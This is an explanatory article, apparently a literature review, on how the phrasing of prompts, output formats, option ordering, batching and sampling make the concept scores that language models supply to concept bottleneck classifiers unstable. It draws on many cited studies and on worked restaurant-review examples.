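# How prompt wording, scoring format and sampling change the concept scores that language models produce

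## How a language model supplies the values in a concept bottleneck

A concept bottleneck model is a classifier that works in two stages. The first stage gives a value to each item on a short list of human-readable concepts, such as "praises the food" for a restaurant review. The second stage predicts the label from those values alone. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced the design in 2020 for classifying images. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into Graph of Concept Predictors* (2026) likewise defines it as a model that predicts each concept from the input alone, and the label from the concepts.

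A concept bottleneck lets people inspect the values between the input and the prediction. A doctor or a content moderator can see which concepts drove a prediction, overwrite a value that looks wrong and get a corrected prediction. Early versions needed experts to choose the concepts and label them on every training example, which made the method expensive. In many text systems, a prompted language model now does the labeling and often proposes the concepts too. A language model in this role is the *scoring model*. The value it supplies for one concept and one text is a *concept score*, conventionally from 0 to 1. The simple model that turns the scores into a prediction, usually linear or logistic, is the *label predictor*. Some designs, such as *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026), learn concept layers inside the network instead of prompting, but prompting remains easier because it needs no concept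 labels.

Human labelers disagree with one another, but prompting also brings in a new kind of error. A scoring model's output can change with the server that handles the request, the wording of the question, the order of the answer options, the rating scale and several other things that have nothing to do with the text.

### One review, two concepts

Take an invented restaurant review whose writer loved the food and mentions a long wait. The task is to predict whether the review is positive overall. Someone building a bottleneck for it first picks the concepts, here "praises the food" and "complains about slow service", and puts each to the scoring model as a question about the review. A fixed rule converts each answer to a number. The label predictor multiplies the numbers by weights that it learned from labeled reviews and adds an intercept. The sum is the logit, and the logistic function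 turns it into a probability:

logit = intercept + Σ (weight × score)

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−logit))

A concept's contribution is its weight multiplied by its score. *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) uses these contributions to explain predictions on restaurant and film reviews. Suppose the scoring model runs twice on the same review and gives slow service a score of 0.5 the first time and 0.8 the second.

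| | Weight | Score, first run | Contribution | Score, second run | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praises the food | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Complains about slow service | −3 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 0.8 | −2.4 |
| Intercept | | | 0.5 | | 0.5 |
| Logit | | | 0.8 | | −0.1 |
| Probability of a positive label | | | 0.69 | | 0.475 |

With a cut-off at 0.5, the predicted label changes from positive to negative, and slow service replaces food as the largest contribution. Slow service overtakes food once its score passes 0.6, where its contribution equals food's (3 × 0.6 = 1.8), but the label changes only when the score passes about 0.77. At a score of 0.7, a user would see the same label as before with a different main reason, so checking only the predicted labels would miss the change.

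### How an answer becomes a number

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt, it computes a raw score z for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(i) = e^(z_i / T) / Σ_j e^(z_j / T)

The software picks one token, appends it to the prompt and repeats the computation for the next. The temperature, T, sharpens the probabilities when it is below 1 and flattens them when it is above 1. If "Yes" has probability 0.6 and "No" has 0.4 at T = 1, then T = 0.5 changes these to 0.69 and 0.31, and T = 2 changes them to 0.55 and 0.45.

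Sampling picks the token at random according to these probabilities, so at T = 1 about six runs in ten would start with "Yes". The formula is undefined at T = 0, so software treats a temperature of zero as a request for greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. Greedy decoding removes the random draw, but a small change in the prompt can still flip the written answer. If the change moves the probability of "Yes" from 0.49 to 0.51, the answer changes from "No" to "Yes", which in the example above would take the slow-service score from 0 to 1 and move the logit by 3.

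The *readout* is the rule that turns the model's output into a number. A *verbalized rating* is what the model writes, such as "4" or "yes". A *token-probability score* is calculated from the probabilities behind the answer, so it requires a model or service that exposes them. *CHiLL* (McInerney, van de Meent and colleagues, 2023) tests both kinds. Its system asks Flan-T5-XXL, an open model, yes/no questions about clinical notes and feeds the results to a logistic regression. In the binary version, a feature is 1 if "yes" is the most probable next token and 0 otherwise, which amounts to using the model's greedy answer. In the continuous version, the feature is p(yes) / (p(yes) + p(no)).

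Labadie-Tamayo, Slijepčević and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models*, use a slightly different rule for hate speech, with adjectives as the concepts. They wanted scores that repeat exactly, and sampled answers vary between runs even at a lowered temperature, so they add up the probabilities of all the tokens that spell "yes" and do not divide the sum by anything. There are several such tokens because a vocabulary has separate entries for versions with capitals, leading spaces or attached punctuation. Their list has six for Llama 2 7B and thirteen for Llama 3.1 8B, three of them German.

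The two token-probability rules give nearly the same score on some prompts, but they can differ when the model puts probability on words other than "Yes" and "No". Suppose the scoring model, asked about slow service, gives 0.5 to "Yes" and 0.125 to "No", and spreads the remaining 0.375 over words that begin a full sentence, such as "The" or "It". These numbers, like the review, are invented. The sum over "yes" tokens is 0.5, while the normalized rule divides that by the total for "Yes" and "No", which gives 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8. These are the two scores in the table, so the choice of readout alone would flip the label here. The binary rule gives a score of 1, which leads to a logit of −0.7 and a probability of 0.33.

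Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues know that their sum leaves out positive answers that begin with some other word. They ignore the missing part because they take the total to be proportional to the part they count. This is harmless if the missing share is the same for every text and every adjective, but that condition seems unlikely to hold exactly. A text that leads the model to answer with a qualified sentence would get a lower score than one that leads it to answer with a plain "yes".

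### What goes into one query

Ludan, Lyu and colleagues (2023) describe Text Bottleneck Models in *Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck*. The method uses a language model for nearly every step. GPT-4 looks at texts that the current bottleneck gets wrong, proposes a new concept that might separate them, and later scores every text on it. The version used was GPT-4-0613, a *snapshot* (a fixed, dated release). The label predictor is a linear or logistic regression, typically trained on 250 texts.

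Each concept is a record containing a name, a description, a question, the possible responses, a guide to when each response applies, and a mapping from responses to numbers. For a product's build quality, "positive" maps to +1, "negative" to −1, and "uncertain" and "not applicable" to 0.

The scoring prompt, printed in full in the paper's appendix, instructs the model to extract snippets of the text as evidence for each response, weigh them in a field called "thoughts", and then choose an answer. A worked example, which judges the build quality in four product reviews, precedes the concept to score and the texts.

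Each query covers one concept and several texts. In the printed example, the concept is the ratio of price to quality, and the texts are a mixed review of a sushi restaurant and a student's praise for a light-rail line. Batching texts saves money, but the restaurant review and the model's answer about it are already in the context when the model assesses the light-rail text, so they can influence that assessment. Order can also affect the answer within a single text, because the answer comes after the snippets and the reasoning, and a different token early on can change it.

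The program then looks up the answer in the mapping. If the output is not valid JSON (the structured text format the prompt requires), or the answer isn't in the mapping, the program records a 0, which is 0.5 on a range from 0 to 1. So a 0.5 for slow service could mean that the review is ambiguous about the wait, that it doesn't mention the wait, or that the model's output was missing a bracket. The lookup can also easily fail because of how a concept is written. The prompt for generating new concepts includes a sample concept that lists "positive" and "negative" as its possible responses but assigns numbers to "high" and "low". With a concept in that form, the program would record even a clear "positive" as a 0.

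Ludan and colleagues checked the model's scores by having students in a graduate AI class answer the same concept questions. On CEBaB, a set of restaurant reviews, the median concept had a correlation of 0.81 with the human scores, and the model chose the same response 89% of the time. On fake news the medians were 0.32 and 55%, partly because the model cannot judge concepts such as "Fact Checking" from the text. I think the restaurant figures are decent evidence that the questions measure roughly what they should. They don't show whether the scores are stable, because the comparison did not include the model's own answers under a second wording. Ludan and colleagues also repeated the whole procedure five times on CEBaB, and the mean squared error of the final predictions ranged from 0.29 to 0.48. But each run chose its own concepts, and the two best runs included concepts close to the label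 itself, such as "Overall Restaurant Quality", so the spread is weak evidence about scoring noise.

BC-LLM, from Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors*, batches the other way round, with one text and many concepts per query. The method keeps a small set of concepts, usually four to six for text, and keeps trying to replace them one at a time:

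1. At the start, the language model extracts short keyphrases from every text and suggests an initial set of concepts.
2. The procedure drops one concept and fits a quick regression to find the keyphrases that best predict what the remaining concepts miss.
3. Given those keyphrases, the language model proposes about ten candidate replacements, each in the form of a yes/no question.
4. The language model scores every text on all the candidates at once.
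5. An accept-or-reject rule from Bayesian statistics compares a candidate with the old concept on the half of the data that played no part in the proposal.

Most of the experiments used GPT-4o-mini, and one on real hospital records used GPT-4o. The sample scoring prompt contains a clinical note and five questions, such as whether the note mentions that the patient has social support. The model must return one JSON object with 1 for each yes and 0 for each no. For unclear cases, the prompt includes the instruction "you may answer with the probability that the answer is a yes". This probability is still a verbalized rating, because the model writes "0.5" as text, and the number may not match its own token probabilities. Feng and colleagues report that the model mostly wrote ones and zeros, which they prefer because graded values can carry extra hints about the label.

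With 800 notes, six concepts and five passes, batching ten questions per query reduces the number of scoring queries from roughly 240,000 to 24,000. However, the ten answers share a context, so the model has already written the first six when it writes the seventh. Feng and colleagues limit the number of candidates to what the model can reliably handle in one batch. The method also selects each concept using scores that the model produced with nine other candidates in the prompt, but those candidates are presumably absent when the model scores a new text later.

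BC-LLM comes with a proof that it converges on the right concepts even when the language model proposes poor ones, which the accept-or-reject step can throw out. The proof assumes that each concept has one definite score for each text, so it doesn't cover unstable scores.

Tan and colleagues use ChatGPT only to prepare training data. It labels each concept as positive, negative or unknown, after a prompt that shows one randomly chosen human-labeled example of each. A smaller network then learns to predict the concepts, and after training it scores new texts without ChatGPT or a prompt. But any effect the prompt had on the labels carries over to the network, and Tan and colleagues concede that the results may be sensitive to how they built the prompt.

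### What the score depends on

In the notation of Feng and colleagues a concept is a function φ(x) of the text x. For a score from a prompted model, a more honest notation would be

score = f(text, question, examples, scale, readout, random draw, hardware, model version)

The score should depend only on the first argument and the concept the question is about. A question about food and a question about waiting should get different answers, but rewording either one without changing its concept should not affect the score. Moving from a five-point to a ten-point scale should also make no difference, apart from some rounding, once both run from 0 to 1.

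The people who build the system choose the question, the examples, the scale and the readout, often quickly, and can hold them fixed. Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues acknowledge that the wording of a prompt affects the answers, but they used one simple template as a proof of concept. They also chose to put a persona, such as a psychologist or a social scientist, before the template, and they could have chosen differently there too.

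The remaining arguments can change between two identical requests. Sampling adds a random draw to every answer. Hardware matters because computers round numbers. McInerney and colleagues ran their model in half precision for speed, and at that precision the order in which a chip adds numbers can change the last digits of the raw scores. This usually doesn't affect the answer, but it can under greedy decoding when two answers have nearly equal scores. The model version can also change. A name like GPT-4-0613 identifies a specific version for as long as the provider keeps that snapshot running, whereas "ChatGPT" has referred to many different models.

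The label predictor receives only the concept scores, not the reasons for them. If the score for slow service is 0.8, it subtracts 2.4, whether the score came from the reviewer's anger about the wait or from a change in the question's wording. In *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models*, Li and Huai (2026) similarly criticize earlier bottlenecks built on language-model labels for ignoring the uncertainty of those labels during training.

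## The phrasing of the question and the layout of the prompt

The question "Does the review complain about slow service?" can change in three ways. First, a paraphrase such as "Is there a complaint about slow service in this review?" keeps the concept, so the score should not change. Second, a new wording can ask about a different concept, as in "Does the review mention slow service?" The reviewer in the earlier example mentions a long wait but may not be complaining about it, so a careful reader could answer no to "complain" and yes to "mention". Third, the layout can change while the words stay the same. For example, a colon replaces a line break, the text comes before the question, or the prompt requires an answer in JSON.

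A score is unstable if it changes with a paraphrase or a new layout. Replacing "complain" with "mention" changes the concept, so the two scores may differ and both be correct. The problem then is that nobody decided which concept the bottleneck should use, and the remedy is to define it. In practice it can be hard to tell which problem you have, because experiments on "equivalent" wordings often include some that aren't equivalent. The measurements below come from text annotation, automated grading and question answering, not from concept bottlenecks.

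### Five wordings of one question

Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, gave a model descriptions of two businesses. Business A sells eco-friendly children's clothes with a subscription, and business B sells sustainable clothing to environmentally conscious millennials. They asked the model to judge, as an investor, which was more likely to succeed, and to answer "A" or "B". They worded the question in five ways, ran each 20 times in August 2025 at temperature 1, and compared the model's probabilities for the answers. They don't name the model for this test, though they used GPT-4o for a related experiment with the same basic question.

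The wordings gave clearly different results (F(4,95) = 32.32, p < 0.001). The F statistic compares the variation between wordings with the variation between repeated runs of the same wording, and would be near 1 if wording made no difference. Replacing "likely" with "probable" moved the result by 3.23 percentage points, which was not significant. Changing the verb to a noun, as in "likelihood of success", moved it by 16.50 points. Moving the investor clause to the end of the sentence gave results that differed from those of the other four wordings by 8.38 to 28.10 points.

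Shifts of this size would matter in the restaurant example, where slow service had a score of 0.5 and a weight of −3. Adding 0.165 to that score would make slow service the largest contribution without changing the label, and adding 0.281 would change the label as well.

But all 100 runs concern the same two businesses, so the result is good evidence that wording can matter this much, but weak evidence of how often it does. Some of the wordings are also doubtful paraphrases. One refers to "an investor in it" before it is clear what "it" is. The version with the clause at the end can be read as asking what would count as success from an investor's point of view, so part of the 28 points may come from a change in the concept being scored.

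Camuffo and colleagues also changed the concept on purpose. Asking which business was the "better idea" gave almost the same result as asking which would succeed, while asking which was "better written" moved the result by 12 to 13 points. Reordering a clause sometimes caused a larger shift, so we can't tell from the size of a shift whether the meaning has changed.

The role assigned to the model had a much larger effect. Its answers as an environmental activist differed from its answers as an investor by 69.36 points and from its answers as a founder by 85.12. Arguably, the model judges by a different standard in each role, so the role is part of the concept's definition. The same applies to the psychologist and social-scientist personas that Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues used in their hate-speech prompts.

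### Separating wording from meaning

Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, tested the two kinds of change side by side. They took six concepts that researchers define in competing ways, such as protest, terrorism and hate speech. One published definition of protest excludes labor strikes, for example, and another includes them. Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B and Claude Sonnet 5 labeled the same texts under each definition, and also under paraphrases that kept a definition's rules. For any two prompts, the measure is

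disagreement = texts with different labels / texts labeled under both prompts

Depending on the concept and the model, disagreement averaged 2.9% to 61.0% across pairs of competing definitions and 1.4% to 22.2% across paraphrases. Changing the definition always had a larger effect than paraphrasing, by a factor of 1.8 to 7.0.

The 61.0% disagreement comes from Sonnet's labels for fake news, where the texts were single sentences and some definitions depend on facts about the news outlet. Under five of the six fake-news prompts, Sonnet gave nearly every text the same label, so the disagreement seems to reflect a change in its default label between prompts more than a new reading of each text.

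The paraphrase figures better measure pure instability. When Mamaev and colleagues paraphrased two protest definitions, 5.1% and 6.2% of Gemma's labels changed, compared with 7.6% and 16.5% of Sonnet's. Sonnet ran without temperature control and with up to 50 texts per prompt, so some of its changes would probably have occurred even with identical wording.

In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) subtract that noise. They tested 25 models as judges of other models' output and of short texts, giving each item to a judge four times, twice with one instruction and twice with a reworded one. They measure the effect of rewording as the judge's agreement with itself on identical instructions minus its agreement across the two wordings. If a judge agrees with itself on 96% of items when the instructions are identical and on 90% when they are reworded (invented figures), the effect is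 six points. The subtraction doesn't work for a very noisy judge, whose agreement is already too low to fall much further, so they don't interpret results where self-agreement on identical instructions is below 0.90.

Rewording the prompt reduced agreement on all four tasks, and on two of them the drop exceeded the threshold set for a meaningful effect. The largest drop was in rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, and it was about three times the next largest. In one of the pairs of factuality prompts, the main change was replacing "factually correct" with "accurate", which is a very mild paraphrase.

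Bellibatlu and colleagues had to withdraw an earlier version of the benchmark, partly because one of its factuality templates reversed the meaning of the answers, which made every judge look less stable than it was. Anyone testing a concept question on paraphrases can make the same mistake, so it's worth reading the paraphrases closely before attributing unstable scores to the model.

### Formatting effects, and how much was parsing

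The best-known results on layout come from *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023), which changed only the formatting of prompts that contained worked examples. LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy on the same task differed by up to 76 percentage points between formats. Larger models, more examples and instruction tuning (extra training on following instructions) did not remove the sensitivity. How well a format worked for one model only weakly predicted how well it would work for another.

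Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argued in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts came from how researchers scored the answers. They tried 12 prompt templates on seven models. On a set of school science questions, the standard deviation of Gemma 2's accuracy across templates was 0.28 when they compared the probabilities of the answer options, and 0.005 when a second language model judged whether its written answers were correct.

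This is a convincing criticism of benchmarks, but it is less reassuring for a bottleneck. McInerney and colleagues use a readout similar to comparing answer probabilities for clinical notes. If a change in layout leads the model to write a correct answer in an unexpected form, Ludan and colleagues' system still records a neutral score.

The average can also stay steady while individual answers change. Hua and colleagues had people check a sample of answers, and correctness was the same under all 12 templates for only 73% of the questions. The total barely moved because some answers became right while others became wrong. An explanation of one prediction depends on the scores for one text, so the changes in the other 27% of questions matter more here than the steady average.

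Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, found that the older results also arose because many of the prompts did not state the task or list the permitted labels. The model then gives the label words tiny probabilities, and comparing them is close to comparing noise. For the base version of LLaMA 3.1 8B on film-review sentiment, adding an instruction and the labels raised average accuracy from 69% to 85% and reduced the standard deviation across ten prompts from 7.25 to 4.28 points. On news topics, however, the instructions lowered accuracy and increased variation when the researchers compared label probabilities.

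The most useful recent figures come from *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), which altered the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks. For each category of change, the table gives the average fall in accuracy across the benchmarks, in percentage points, from the original prompt to the worst version. Padding means extra spaces, quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt.

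| Model | Paraphrases | Padding | Typos and spacing inside the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.38 | 1.87 | 6.49 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 5.66 | 0.77 | 9.32 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.49 | 5.41 | 7.54 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.88 | 6.65 | 7.49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.00 | 21.61 | 9.42 |

Padding has little effect on the two commercial models but still severely affects the small Llama. Paraphrases do little harm except to GPT-5. Romanou and colleagues used GPT-4o to write the paraphrases, and suggest that this may have made some questions easier by standardizing the language. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy varied despite the zero, since its best and worst paraphrase results were 3.23 points apart. Choosing the worst version also exaggerates the falls somewhat, because each prompt ran only once and some of the difference is chance. In a bottleneck, typos would normally be in the review, where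 the person writing the prompt can't control them.

A few studies report hardly any prompt effect. *EconEvals* (2025) found that prompt changes explained 0.31% of the variance in a score for patience, while the choice of model explained 97.9%. This is weak evidence about the effect of rewording a concept, because the 36 prompts differed only in the human names they contained, and because large differences between models make any prompt effect look small as a share of the total variance.

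### Asking for JSON and enforcing it

Most bottlenecks need answers that a program can read, which usually means JSON. The prompt can simply ask for it. Alternatively, the software can enforce the format through constrained decoding, which removes every token that would break the format and rescales the rest:

p′(i) = p(i) / Σ p(j), summed over the permitted tokens j

Suppose the model gives "The" a probability of 0.5 as the first word of its answer, "Yes" 0.3 and "No" 0.2, and without restrictions would write "The reviewer mentions a wait but doesn't complain." If the format permits only "Yes" and "No", greedy decoding produces "Yes", even though the unrestricted answer means "No".

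*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) measures the effect of asking for JSON separately from the effect of enforcing it. Asking for JSON changed accuracy by between +5.7 and −3.4 points across three models. Enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B. The effect of enforcement therefore differed greatly between two 8-billion-parameter models given the same task and format.

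Enforcing an output format generally causes fewer problems for newer and larger models. In *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (2026), restricting plain-text answers to the valid labels corrected 1.66% of Llama 3.2 1B's answers on a set of banking queries, but turned 11.59% from right to wrong. For Gemma 4 31B, neither figure exceeded 0.05% on any of five datasets. In *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), enforcement changed the accuracy of extracted values by between −0.7 and +3.3 points for two Gemini models and GPT-5.4, on a small test of 115 items. Very large formats can still cause failures. In *ExtractBench* (2026), none of the providers' structured modes produced valid output for a form with 369 fields, though a bottleneck with ten concepts is far smaller.

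The order of the fields also matters, since an explanation can influence the answer only if it comes first. In *Constrained Decoding* (2026), models first reasoned in ordinary text and then gave the answer in either JSON or plain text. Given the same reasoning, all six models did at least slightly better in JSON than in plain text. On a letter puzzle, for instance, Qwen3.5-4B scored 84.1% in plain text and 87.7% in JSON. This suggests leaving room for free text before the answer when the model has to reason about a concept.

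### Several concepts in one prompt

BC-LLM scores about ten candidate concepts in one query to save money. Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026), in *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, tested this kind of batching on tweets about content moderation, using eight models and labels from trained research assistants. For every model except GPT-5-nano, accuracy with up to ten variables per query was within 2.2 points of accuracy with one. With 25 variables, GPT-5-nano lost 15.5 points and the other seven models lost between 1.6 and 6.1.

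A four-variable prompt padded with background text to the length of the 25-variable one performed like the ordinary four-variable prompt. The loss with 25 variables therefore came from the number of questions, not the prompt's length.

Ludan and colleagues put several texts in each query instead. Pipal and colleagues found that six of the eight models stayed within 2 points of their single-tweet accuracy with up to 100 tweets in a prompt. For several models, accuracy on topic labels rose with larger batches, possibly because the model could infer the categories from the other tweets. This also means that a tweet's label can depend on the other tweets in the prompt.

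The evidence is less reassuring for numerical scores. Camuffo and colleagues had four models rate one business venture from 0 to 100 on ten criteria, either in ten separate prompts or in a single prompt, with 30 runs each way. The scores from the two layouts differed at the 5% level in 31 of the 40 comparisons (ten criteria for each of four models), apparently without a correction for multiple comparisons. They measured the size of each shift by the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance that scores would have to move to turn one set into the other. The largest shift was 15.33 points, for GPT-4o's rating of how well the venture summary was structured. GPT-5's largest was 9.57 points, or about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

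The two findings are compatible. A rating can move from 62 to 70 without changing a yes/no label, and accuracy can stay level while some labels improve and others get worse. If the bottleneck uses yes/no concepts, putting ten in one prompt looks acceptable for most of the models that Pipal and colleagues tested. Graded scores need a direct comparison, preferably on far more than one text.

Camuffo and colleagues also reordered the ten criteria in the joint prompt, which changes the answers that come before each rating. All ten of GPT-4o's ratings shifted significantly, by up to 11.23 points. GPT-5's ratings shifted less, with significant changes on five criteria and a maximum shift of 4.50 points. Reordering also changes each question's position in the prompt, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of earlier answers.

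This influence could take the form of a halo effect, in which a good impression on one criterion raises the scores on others. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses one criterion per query by default for this reason. Language models may be no more prone to the effect than people. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compares essay graders on two sets of essays. On the first set, the median halo among the models was 0.19, while the human raters had 0.36 and 0.47. On the second, the models' median was 0.37, while the human raters had 0.53 and 0.59. But these values depend heavily on the statistical method, and a separate analysis gave the same human raters halo values between 0 and 0.26.

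### Whether a written definition steadies the score

A definition should help when the model has been guessing what the concept means. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) rewrote the instructions for a political text task with clearer definitions, inclusion and exclusion rules, and guidance on mixed cases. Agreement between human coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Most of the recent models also agreed more with humans, and several reached 0.54 to 0.64. However, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B did worse with the longer instructions, which suggests that a small scoring model may need a short definition.

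This shows that the original concept was vague, but not that scores became less sensitive to paraphrase. There is little direct evidence on that. Mamaev and colleagues included full definitions in all their prompts, and rewording the prompts still changed up to 22.2% of labels. They didn't test prompts without definitions, so we can't tell from their results whether leaving the definitions out would have raised that figure.

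*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) tests GPT-4o-mini with an original scoring guide, a reworded version and a version with the criteria in reverse order. Methods that fed the guide directly to the model generally had larger shifts than RULERS, which turns the guide into a fixed specification and later adjusts the distribution of the scores. Because RULERS does both, its smaller shifts can't be attributed to the specification alone. The difference between the methods was smaller for short, simple guides, so RULERS would probably help less with a one-line concept question than with a long essay rubric.

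A score can also be stable because the definition has little effect on it. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the written criterion for 1,000 health conversations and kept the conversation and the response the same. The verdict should have flipped every time, but it flipped in only 16.8% of cases with Gemma and 32.2% with LLaMA. Mistral-7B wrote the reversed criteria, which were only spot-checked by hand, so a few may have been faulty, but that could hardly explain most of the failures.

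The concept's name may affect the scores, even when the prompt also defines the concept. Mamaev and colleagues cite an experiment by He and colleagues in which a fuller codebook improved labeling, but every method did very badly when the definitions were attached to the wrong label names. If someone building a bottleneck names a concept "bad service" but defines it as slow service only, reviews that mention rude waiters may therefore still get high scores. Testing some reviews that describe rude waiters but quick service would reveal this, while paraphrases of the question that all keep the name "bad service" could easily miss it.

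## The order of answer options and the examples shown in the prompt

Many concepts need more than a yes or a no. A review can praise the speed of service, complain about it or not mention it, so the prompt might offer "positive", "negative" and "not mentioned". These options have to be listed in some order and may be labeled A, B and C. If the prompt includes solved examples, they also come in some order. Reordering the options or examples doesn't change the concept, so it shouldn't change the score. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) calls this property permutation invariance and defines it for a model's average performance, but a bottleneck needs it for every text.

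### Preferring a place in the list or a letter

A model can favor an option because of its place in the list (position bias) or because of its label (token bias). The two are hard to tell apart in an ordinary list, where A always comes first.

*Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) tested 20 models on multiple-choice questions. LLaMA-30B answered 53.1% of one set of exam questions correctly. Its accuracy rose to 68.2% when the correct answer was always option A and fell to 41.2% when it was always option D.

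Moving the answers shows that a bias exists, but not which kind, because the letter and the place change together. To separate them, the letters have to move independently of the places. Take two options, and put each of them first equally often, so that the model's opinion of their content cancels out. Then measure the log-odds of choosing the first option, ln(p / (1 − p)), once with that option labeled A and once with it labeled B:

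log-odds when the first option is A = position effect + letter effect

log-odds when the first option is B = position effect − letter effect

If the two averages are 0.6 and −0.2 (invented figures), the position effect is 0.2 and the letter effect is 0.4, so this model's bias is mainly toward the letter A.

Zheng and colleagues used a similar design. They measured bias as the standard deviation, across answer letters, of the share of correct answers a model found. For GPT-3.5-turbo this was 5.5 points with ordinary lists and 5.1 with shuffled letters, but 1.0 when they removed the letters and the model wrote out the option. So most of its bias was a preference for particular letters. Position bias was less consistent across models and benchmarks. LLaMA-30B still had a pronounced bias without letters, and removing them slightly increased the bias of two Llama 2 models on two of the three benchmarks.

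They advise against removing the option letters because accuracy usually fell without them. But for the open models, removing the letters meant comparing the probabilities of whole options, which is a different and often worse way to read a model's answer. GPT-3.5-turbo wrote out its choice instead, and its accuracy changed by −0.5 and +0.6 points on two benchmarks. Leaving out the letters therefore looks like an easy improvement for a concept with three short answers.

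Models also tend to prefer answer words that were frequent in their training text, which Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) call common-token bias. In *Calibrate Before Use*, they found that GPT-3 chose the category "book" 11 times as often as "artist" on a dataset where both categories were equally common. "Positive" may have a similar advantage over a rarer phrase such as "not mentioned".

Much of the early evidence for order effects came from the probability of the answer's first token. *Look at the Text* (2024) examined whether the written answers of instruction-tuned models were equally sensitive to order. According to its full title, these models are more robust "than you think". This is another reason to test order effects with the readout that the bottleneck will use.

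### Averaging over the orders

Suppose a scoring model is rating what a review says about the speed of service. Without bias, it would give a probability of 0.10 to "positive", 0.50 to "negative" and 0.40 to "not mentioned". Its bias doubles the weight of whichever option comes first, and the three probabilities are then rescaled to add up to 1. The table shows three rotations of the options, so that each one comes first once.

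| Order of the options | Positive | Negative | Not mentioned | Most probable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, negative, not mentioned | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.36 | Negative |
| Negative, not mentioned, positive | 0.07 | 0.67 | 0.27 | Negative |
| Not mentioned, positive, negative | 0.07 | 0.36 | 0.57 | Not mentioned |
| Average | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.40 | Negative |

With the third order, greedy decoding gives "not mentioned" instead of "negative", which moves the score from 0 to 0.5 on a 0-to-1 scale under Ludan and colleagues' mapping. Averaging the probabilities over the three orders brings them within 0.01 of the unbiased values. A geometric mean (the cube root of the three probabilities multiplied together, then rescaled) would recover those values exactly, because this bias doubles each option's weight in just one of the three orders. If the service returns only written answers, a majority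 vote across the three orders also gives "negative".

In general, the averaged probability of an option o over K orders is

p_avg(o) = (1/K) Σ_k p(o | order k)

Testing every order of n options takes n! queries, but rotating the options takes only n, so five options need 5 queries instead of 120. Zheng and colleagues found that other sets of n orders worked about as well, provided that each option took each place once. Voting or averaging across orders can't correct a model that ignores the text and always picks the first option, but averaging would give equal probabilities for all the options, which at least reveals the problem.

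Their other method, PriDe, needs fewer queries because it rotates the options for only a small share of the texts, such as 5%. It uses these texts to estimate how much the model favors each letter. It then queries the model once for each remaining text and divides that preference out of the resulting probabilities. This assumes that the preference is the same for every text. PriDe did not help in a newer test in *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). On Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the share of labels that changed when the class numbering was reversed was 0.7 points higher with PriDe than without it.

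Order effects also appear in judgments with no single right answer. *DelegationBench* (2026) asks models whether an AI agent should act, ask for permission, request missing information or refuse, and compares their answers with three annotators' votes on 156 scenarios. Balancing the order of the options improved every model's calibration against those votes. Camuffo and colleagues swapped the order of their two business descriptions and found visible shifts for GPT-4o and o4-mini and a smaller one for GPT-4o-mini. However, they tested only one pair, with only 20 runs per order.

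A strong preference for one option is easy to misread if the order of the options is never swapped. In Camuffo and colleagues' comparison of six models, Gemini 2.0 Flash chose business A in every run, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose business B in 85% of its runs. The order apparently stayed fixed, so we can't tell whether each model favored the business itself or its position in the prompt.

### Yes/no questions and reversed scales

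Averaging over both orders of a yes/no question takes one extra query, but it may often be unnecessary. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), which studies models' tendency to agree with users, found mostly small order effects. The exception was GPT-5-mini, which leaned toward the last-listed option by up to 23.3 percentage points on yes/no questions. When it restated its verdict in an open answer, it leaned toward the first-listed option by up to 15.8 points. A correction estimated with one answer format could therefore increase the order bias in another.

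A prompt can reverse a rating scale in two ways that are easy to confuse. It can list the same scale from 5 down to 1, which changes only the order, or it can reverse the meaning of the numbers, so that 1 is the best score and 5 the worst. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that the listing order affects the scores models give as graders, and recommends listing the levels in descending order.

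Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, tested the second change on seven models that graded texts on five benchmarks. They reversed the numbers, kept the descriptions of the levels, and converted the results back. On a five-point scale the conversion is

converted score = 6 − reversed score

so a 2 on the reversed scale becomes a 4. They also ran the normal scale twice, so that they could subtract ordinary noise as Bellibatlu and colleagues did for reworded instructions.

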